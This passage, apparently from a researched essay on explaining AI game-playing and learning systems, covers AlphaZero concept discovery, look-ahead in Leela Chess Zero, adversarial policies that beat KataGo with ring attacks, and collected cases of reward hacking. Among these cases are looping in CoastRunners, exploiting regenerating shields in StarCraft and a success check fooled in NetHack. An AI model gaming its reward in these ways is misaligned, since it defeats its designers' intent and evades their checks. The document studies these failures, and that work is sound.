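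minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ J

- v is the direction they want to find, with one weight for each number in the layer.
- ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Making it small sets most of them to zero, so that v contains nothing irrelevant.
- z⁺(t) is the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line, which is T moves long.
- z⁻(t, j) is the activity after t moves of a rejected line that leaves the chosen one at move j. The last branching point they use, J, is generally T − 5, so that every rejected line is reasonably long.

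If the plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Taken literally, the problem has a useless answer, because a v of all zeros satisfies every inequality. To get a useful one, one has to require the chosen line to score higher by some fixed margin.

For example, suppose a layer has three numbers. After one move they are (4, 3, 7) in the chosen line and (4, 1, 8) in the rejected one, and after two moves they are (3, 5, 2) and (4, 2, 2). Only the second number is higher in the chosen line both times. With a required margin of 1, the solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which gives the chosen line a lead of 1 after the first move and 1.5 after the second. In AlphaZero, the same calculation picks a few numbers out of thousands.

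Schut and colleagues looked mainly in the network's late layers. They counted the independent directions that the network's activity covers in grandmasters' games and in AlphaZero's own. In layer 19, they found 7,857 for the grandmasters' games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% more. In the layer that produces the moves, the difference was about 3%. This shows that AlphaZero's games put the network into states that human games do not, though the extra directions need not all correspond to ideas.

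To find difficult positions, the researchers chose ones in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the other.

### Filtering the candidates

Most directions found this way are of no interest, since they may represent something every player knows or apply to only one position. The team first filtered them by testing whether each concept could be taught to another network. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. As the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions until its move probabilities were closer to the finished program's, then tested it on the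 rest.

This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. With the remaining candidates, a student program could learn from a small set of positions what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play, and it learned more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

However, the students who had studied a concept also did better on the random positions than the students who had studied random positions, so part of what they gained must have been general skill. The filter is therefore useful for finding positions that teach chess very well, but its results are weaker evidence that each set teaches one particular idea.

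The second filter tested each direction for novelty. The team tried to rebuild the direction from the main patterns of activity in human games, then from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave a smaller error at every number of patterns tried. This removed 27.1% of the directions left after the first filter, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would survive both.

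An idea counts as novel here if it is unusual in the games people have played, as AlphaZero's network represents those games. A grandmaster may therefore already know a "novel" idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters as students

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines of play it had calculated, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The players saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

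| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The players committed to a move before they saw the answer, so the result doesn't depend on their memory of what they would have played, which makes it better evidence than most of what people have said about move 37.

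But the study is very small, and the fourth player gained just one puzzle. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which can't be right if they calculated it across the 13 concepts. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero, so there was probably some improvement. Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept.

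What the players learned is less clear. No control group of grandmasters studied equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles on unrelated themes. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the team divided them at random. The players may also have noticed in the second phase that the answer was usually a strange-looking move, and started looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for unobvious ideas routinely. That may be true, but a player who starts at 0 out of 12 has good reason to change how he searches for a move. A control group, which the students in the network experiment had, would have settled the matter.

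The puzzles are easier to explain than the concepts. In one, a grandmaster put his bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's shelter, although the detour seems to give Black a free move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

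This domain explanation is very good because it gives the one detail on which the plan depends and what would happen without it. In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues explain this plan too, but admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's direction with those for known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. These links are a start, but they would not enable anyone to recognise a third example.

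The method therefore gets closer to the idea behind a strategy than probing does, though nobody can yet put the idea into words. One grandmaster went from zero to two out of four on this concept, so he may have learned something that neither he nor the researchers could state. Students whose coaches teach by example often can't say what they have learned either.

### Look-ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

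A player who sacrifices a piece has usually worked out what will happen next. AlphaZero does much of this looking ahead in its search, outside the network, but the network may do some of it too. McGrath and colleagues found hints of this in the largest errors of their probe for Stockfish's evaluation. In all 12 positions that the probe rated much too highly for White, White could take the black queen. Stockfish's formula could leave out such captures because its search always plays these exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network needs to predict the capture.

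In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on a chess network to test whether it had learned to look ahead. They used the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with the program's search switched off. The network processes each position only once, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

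This network is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates all the lists in each of its 15 layers. It calculates the probability of an immediate move from the lists for the squares that move involves. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that if the network represents future moves, it does so in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

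"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies the chess program Leela on puzzles meant to require looking ahead. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third.

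#### Swapping activity between positions

The main experiment uses activation patching. The researchers make a second version of the puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that alters the best move. They run the network on both versions. Then they run it on the original again, but replace its internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the network now gives the right move a lower probability, the original numbers held information it needed to choose that move.

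A crude change would disturb everything at once, so the team generated many small changes at random and kept those that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. This focuses the experiment on what Leela can do and the weaker network can't. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which continues the work on the same network, explains that Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Jenner's team retrained it to use only the current position, with no loss of strength, so that they had just one board to alter.

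In the knight sacrifice, the most important square in the early layers is the one the researchers changed. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give mate, and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight moves now. The same pattern holds on average for all the puzzles. In layer 10, swapping the numbers on the third move's destination square lowers the log odds of the right move by 1.88, which would cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The same swap on an unrelated square lowers the log odds by only 0.55, enough to cut 50% to 37%, even when the researchers pick the most sensitive of the 61 such squares in each puzzle.

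One route for this information is an attention head in layer 12. Attention heads in a transformer copy information between squares, and this one often copies from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero all at once had much less effect.

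Other heads seem to compute what the future move would achieve. Some link squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops and rooks. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its destination square, so that the network could not compute what the rook would attack from there. Blocking the heads that matched the moving piece in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that had enough moves left. Blocking the heads for a different type of piece had little effect.

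#### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity. Given the destination of the first move, it found the destination of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe got only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The 92% accuracy applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clearly best line, so it doesn't measure how well anyone could forecast Leela's play in an ordinary game. The probe alone also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The patching supplies much of that evidence, because disturbing the activity on the same square changes the move.

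Together these experiments explain part of the computation, which the AlphaZero probes could not do. They add nothing to our understanding of the chess, since any club player can see why a sacrifice that leads to mate next move is good. The network seems to use information about the player's own next move, but the opponent's reply in between had no comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are not sure why. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. The first two moves end on the same square in 83% of them, compared with 47% in the original collection, generally because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The results are weaker for puzzles where they don't. The experiments also follow only one line of play. The team did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which would be searching rather than just looking ahead.

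The designers might have foreseen that the policy network would learn to look ahead, if not the details of how it does so. They train it to imitate a search's choices, and a network that can look a few moves ahead will imitate them better than one that can't. McGrath and colleagues made this argument about AlphaZero in 2021, though only after they had seen their results.

### Corrections since 2024

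A network that can look ahead may not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies the same Leela network and concludes that its learned priors, meaning its preferences for some moves over others, override look-ahead. Jenner's puzzles were unlikely to show this, because the team had excluded all those that Leela got wrong.

One possible cause is the training. Leela learns to imitate the choices of a search that, like AlphaGo's, seldom visits moves its own policy network rates as unlikely. A good move that looks bad may therefore get a low probability in the training data, and the network will learn to give it one even if it can calculate why the move works. If this is right, the look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues is a real part of the computation but a poor basis for predicting the next move, which would also require knowing how strongly the network favors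 the alternatives.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) compares strong and weak play within one network, Maia-3, which imitates human players, mistakes included, at a chosen skill level. Its weights are the same at every level, but at higher levels its play depends on attention in deeper layers. The paper notes a parallel with people, who plan further ahead as they become more expert. The parallel is suggestive, but a deeper layer is a later stage of calculation about the current position and needn't have anything to do with later moves. Jenner's methods could test whether it does. If Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher levels, disturbing the squares of future moves should harm its play more at master level than at beginner level.

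## The weakness found in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was for years the strongest Go program that anyone could download. It learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Professionals study with it, and researchers have used it to grade move 37 and decades of human play. Unlike AlphaGo and Libratus, which surprised people by outplaying them, KataGo surprised its users by losing nearly every time to a program that plays like a beginner.

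### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The adversary trained only on its own moves so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program trained by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

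The team started the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo, because a player that always loses has little to learn from. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Later they increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary exploited KataGo's habit of passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and KataGo without search would pass while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer play. The adversary won 99.9% of these games after using only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. The team had switched off the settings meant to make KataGo behave like a human player, which some people suspected were behind the early passing. When the team barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games, which confirms that KataGo had lost because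 of its passing.

They then trained a second adversary with the ban in place, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. It found a much more serious weakness.

### The ring

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it.

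Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which the adversary plays White. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts a small square group that would normally have no hope of surviving. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. From move 74 the adversary slowly builds a second wall around the outside. KataGo could save the ring at any time before move 189 and then win by a huge margin, and someone who had played for only a few months might find the right move. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring. In such games its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

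The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. The team estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical fix. The search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network, so it can easily miss the danger unless it follows the moves all the way to the capture. The adversary also learned to put KataGo in a lost position longer before the capture. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when an earlier version beat it at 1,600 simulations,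 and 8.4 moves after when the finished version beat it at ten million. The team gave KataGo a billion simulations in five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### A surprise from a weaker player

The adversary plays Go at a novice's level. It was ranked about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Under the Elo formula, a program that scores 97.3% against KataGo should be about 620 points stronger than KataGo. The formula fails here because it treats strength as a single number, so anyone who beats KataGo should also beat the people KataGo beats.

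Most club players are better than the adversary, so Vinge's principle can't explain why nobody predicted this strategy. The adversary found the ring because it played about a million games against one opponent, KataGo, and kept whatever worked. KataGo's human users had no reason to search that way. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in three years of heavy use by professionals and enthusiasts.

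The case also shows a limit to how far observers should trust a strong player's odd moves. A spectator who saw KataGo ignore the threat to its ring could have reasoned, as Yudkowsky did about AlphaGo, that the program had probably seen something people had missed. That inference would probably be right against ordinary opponents, but here it would have been wrong in almost every game, because KataGo's record of wins came from opponents who did not build rings.

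### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, although its search still predicted replies as if it were playing KataGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People did much better once they understood the idea. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs.

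This is an excellent domain explanation by the teaching test. "Let it surround a small group, then surround the surrounders" is short enough to remember, and a good player who knows it can win games they would otherwise lose. Nobody has drawn a comparable lesson from move 37. Why the ring works against KataGo is a separate question that requires a trace explanation.

### Why the network misjudges the ring

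Wu proposed the most detailed account of the weakness, in a comment on the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, and information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. In a line of stones with three liberties, the total at the end is three, but in a ring with three liberties, the total can go round again, reaching six after two laps and nine after three. The network would then rate a group that is about to die as very safe.

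To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of the points it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training does little to make the network learn this. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

Wu's best evidence is that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but keep the inner stones surrounded. The essay's author had doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems about liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo should be able to solve those if the ring itself causes the error. The edits show that the closed ring matters, but not that the network counts anything twice. Wu's account would also have to explain why the mistake occurs even though KataGo's programmers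 supply liberty counts as an input.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network by comparing its activity on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, one with a closed ring and one without. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of numbers covering the board) changed across the whole board. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels, but moving a stone in an already broken ring did not. These channels are clearly related to the ring, but the team did not alter them to see whether KataGo's judgement would change. Other differences had already appeared in earlier layers, so the original error may lie there. The experiment therefore narrows down where to look but does not confirm Wu's account or any other.

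*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether convolution caused the weakness. The researchers built a Go program of top professional strength on a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A new adversary beat it with rings in 78% of games, even when the program ran 65,536 simulations per move. In a ring position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, although Black was ahead. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The weakness therefore does not require convolution. A transformer might also learn to count in a way that fails on rings. Wu had written beforehand that he had "no idea" whether a transformer would do better. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the new results, had guessed that convolution was the problem and accepted that the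 results showed otherwise.

Another explanation is that rings are rare. Adam Gleave, who managed the original project, gave this as a likely reason in the Financial Times' *Man Beats AI at Go* (2023). *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) suggests the same cause for a different network's errors on a rare pattern, in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones in order to capture in return. Rarity is surely part of the explanation, since KataGo improved when Wu added ring positions to its training. But programs trained on a great many rings still lose to new rings.

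Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to correct a mistake that both sides share. They reached this view mostly by ruling out other explanations, and did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

### Repairs and fresh opponents

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

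Besides the transformer, Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's repair and a repair of their own, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. During KataGo's turns, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary.

| Repaired program | New opponent's method | Simulations per move | New opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
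| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. At 65,536 simulations, the best ring attacks on the three repaired versions of KataGo won 27–35%, 56% and 42% of games. The opponent that left many stones open to capture won only 4% at 4,096 simulations. Each repair also worked well against the attacks it was meant for. After Wu added positions from the two December attacks, their win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another opponent that won games against the updated program.

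Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that with much more of this training, KataGo would take too much compute to exploit. The May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much training of this kind as the May 2023 one. Yet the researchers needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to reach a 75% win rate against it, compared with 1,155 GPU-days to reach 47% the year before. The comparison is rough, because the later attack started from the earlier one and the two networks had different designs, but it gives no sign that the compute required was becoming prohibitive.

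### Could developers foresee the next attack?

Anyone who knew about the ring in 2023 could have forecast the next kind of attack well. Every adversary in the nine rounds used a ring, and so did those trained separately against the final version and against the transformer. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to take one back, but cannot because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its inputs mark the moves the rule forbids, so a developer would have had little reason to look for a weakness there.

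A human player needs to know only the general kind of attack to expect. The rings differ in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, but the defence is nearly always to capture the inner stones in time. The repaired networks did not generalise from one ring to another. To protect them by adding training positions, developers would have needed to predict the specific attacks much more closely, and they could find these only by training the attacker themselves. Over the nine rounds, this took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

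A failed attack is also poor evidence that a program is safe. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with deep search. Tseng and colleagues guessed that starting a new adversary from this successful one would produce a stronger attack on the nine-round program than starting from an early version. The new adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations but only 5% at 4,096, about the same as the adversary that started from an early version.

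### Whether the weakness was to be expected

Researchers had good reason to expect some weaknesses in Go programs, because a trained network is likely to fail in positions it has rarely met. They had known since 2014 that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier fail. In 2020 Gleave and others trained adversaries that beat simulated robots in much the same way. Go programmers also knew of particular blind spots, such as long diagonal chases called ladders, and had patched several by hand. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach.

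But before 2022 there were also reasons to expect that superhuman Go programs would be hard to exploit. In idealised forms, self-play provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. On that view, a beginner should have had no chance against KataGo. The team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. One of them later reported that some specialists in multi-agent systems considered the failure of simple self-play "textbook level material", but that was in 2023, after the result was known.

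People could therefore have correctly predicted that KataGo had some weakness, but the same prediction would have been correct for any program that plays imperfectly. They could not have inferred from it that a novice could win 97% of the time, or where to look for the weakness. The more specific expectation that greater strength would protect a program from weak opponents was wrong. As the transformer grew stronger during training, it lost more often to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

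## Agents that exploited loopholes in their tasks

The adversary that beat KataGo did what its designers had trained it to do. Many other agents have earned high scores by doing something their designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but the simulator or equipment allows something the designers thought impossible or never considered.

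Most of the evidence comes from two collections of stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best of many candidate designs or programs with random changes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, August 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more broadly. Of these, 16 are newly documented, with firsthand accounts from the researchers, and 10 come from the public record. A few are welcome surprises, such as move 37, Mario Krenn's quantum experiments and the mathematical programs found by FunSearch, but most concern loopholes.

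Neither collection can show how often agents exploit loopholes, because both leave out the runs that went as intended. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", and Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. But the stories show that certain failures are possible, and the better ones record what the researchers expected and how they found out they were wrong.

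### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. At every step after that, the hiders earned +1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The agents earned nothing for touching a box or ramp, because the researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools.

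An early version of the arena had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards with it for ever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won this way. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's findings, reports that the hiders learned this trick only in rare cases. Both could be true if the hiders learned it in few training runs but always won once they had. The team then walled in the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

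In the finished arena, the agents went through six stages:

1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps up to the forts and jumped in.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
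5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to "surf". They took a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, got onto the box and rode it to the fort.
6. By 458 million, the hiders had learned to lock every box before building.

Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that the team had predicted hiding, chasing and forts, and that none of the first four stages surprised them. That is believable for the ramps too, since the designers had put them there and an agent can do little with a ramp except climb it. Baker and colleagues thought the fourth stage would be the last. If they had stopped training at any point in the next 270 million games, they would not have learned that they were wrong. OpenAI wrote in its own post on the project that the agents found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

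Box surfing is easy to explain. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this whether or not the agent is touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can push itself along and take the box with it. The hiders' defence was locking the ramps, which stopped the seekers from moving them but not from climbing them.

The team's statistics would not have revealed any of this. They showed only a slight rise in how far boxes moved during the main part of the game, and a box moves the same distance whether an agent pushes it or rides it, so somebody had to watch the games to see the difference. Baker and colleagues expect watching to become impractical as such environments grow.

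Surfing is not clearly a loophole. The paper presents it as one of six emergent strategies and later lists it among the agents' exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". The designers wanted inventive tool use, which surfing is, but they also wanted behaviour that would make sense in a physical world.

The stages also depended on the training settings. When the team varied the arenas less, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes just ran away with boxes as shields. Agents trained on smaller batches of experience never learned the ramp defence. Baker and colleagues had earlier forecast that strategies would not go beyond the first four, and they now concluded that strategies in this arena would probably not go beyond the six they had seen.

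### High scores for the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

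Suppose a boat hits 40 targets on its way to the finish. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three per lap, so it has hit more after 14 laps. To foresee this, the designers would have needed to know that targets reappear, that three are close together and that the boat has time for enough laps.

A more general warning was already available. DeepMind (2020) uses CoastRunners to illustrate the danger of rewarding an agent for steps along the way, which can change the best strategy unless the rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version of such a scheme, the designer gives each position s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns

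Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If a boat is rewarded for changes in its distance along the course, driving forward earns points, driving back loses as many, and circling back to the same spot earns nothing. Researchers had known this since 1999. They could infer from it that a reward for hitting targets might go wrong, but not that a boat would spend the race in a lagoon.

A similar mistake affected the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier. The agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's health and shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare enemies with regenerating shields, wait for them to recover, and then damage the shields again.

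The score could have revealed this loophole. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that the designers scaled the reward so that the total should be at most 20, but regeneration can push it higher. For example, ignoring bonuses, an agent that directly kills a lone enemy with 100 points of health and 50 of shield does 150 points of damage and earns 20. If the agent lets the shield fully regenerate three times before killing the enemy, it does 300 points of damage and earns 40.

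Agents in the same battles also learned to leave the fighting to the game's own program. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalls that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents were running outside the area where they had control. The game's program, which was fairly good, then took over the soldiers.

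The designers knew that this program could interfere. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) explains that the designers limited its influence because idle soldiers would otherwise return fire automatically. They may have done this before or after they saw the agents leave the area.

Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. They added a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time at a task that earlier methods had often failed. But when the researchers examined its games, they found that it stayed on the first level and looked for a yellow mould to eat.

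Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changes at random each turn. The success check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. If 400 kinds of monster were equally likely to appear, an agent that spent 400 turns beside one monster would have about a 63% chance of "meeting" the Oracle at least once.

### Loopholes in physical equipment

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a board of switches and transistors. They left out the capacitors that normally set the timing to see whether evolution could use physical properties that engineers ignore. The algorithm rewarded circuits for producing any signal, for having a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second and for keeping it steady.

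One evolved circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuit was a radio. The tracks on the board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified signals that seemed to come from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal the circuit picked up could appear steady throughout the sample. The researchers had hoped evolution would exploit the hardware's physics, but they had not expected it to produce a receiver.

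A tokamak uses magnetic coils to confine the extremely hot gas, or plasma, needed for nuclear fusion. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to control one. Martin Riedmiller, a leader of the project, said in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists had doubted this could work because their own controllers had taken years to design. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, partly by using coils installed for another purpose.

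Those coils put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy and asked the team never to use it again. They had always known that using the coils this way was a bad idea, but this had seemed too obvious to mention, so nobody had written it into the training program as a constraint.

### What the explanations cover

| Case | What the designers expected | How they noticed | What explained it |
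|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | No new strategies after the ramp defence | Watching the games | Agents can push themselves while standing on a box |
| CoastRunners | A high score would mean finishing the race | Watching the boat | Targets reappear |
| StarCraft | Agents would learn to fight | Watching the battles | The game's own program takes over outside the control area |
| NetHack | The agent would travel down to the Oracle | Examining its games | The success check accepts a hallucinated Oracle |
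| Evolved radio | A self-contained oscillator | Oscilloscope | The circuit amplifies outside signals |
| Tokamak | Physicists doubted it would work | Seeing which coils it used | The reward ignored mechanical strain |
| PAIRED | Hard but fair tasks | Training failed and the forces looked unequal | Helping one agent pays, but how the system recognised it is unknown |

Most of these explanations fit in a sentence, whereas experts still disagree about how much move 37 mattered. The designers had built or chosen the environment, so once they saw the behaviour, they could find the rule or physical effect that let it score well. They could often test the explanation by changing the environment. When the tokamak team removed the extra coils and retrained the controller, it learned to control the plasma without them.

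These are domain explanations, and none describes what the agent's network computes. A designer who only wants to close the loophole seldom needs to know that. In the PAIRED case, however, the missing part is in the trace.

Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020 as a way to generate useful training tasks. It trains an agent called the protagonist on tasks that another network, the adversary, invents. A third agent, the antagonist, tries the same tasks, and the adversary's reward is

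(antagonist's score) − (protagonist's score).

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible task, because both agents fail it. It should therefore look for tasks that are possible but the protagonist has not yet mastered.

The team then tried this with a simulated robot, letting the adversary change a joint's resistance as the robot moved. The adversary seemed to apply much stronger forces to the protagonist than to the antagonist. This could raise its reward, which was the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If both agents would score 80 under equal forces, the adversary would get 0, but by helping the antagonist reach 90 and holding the protagonist to 10, it would get 80.

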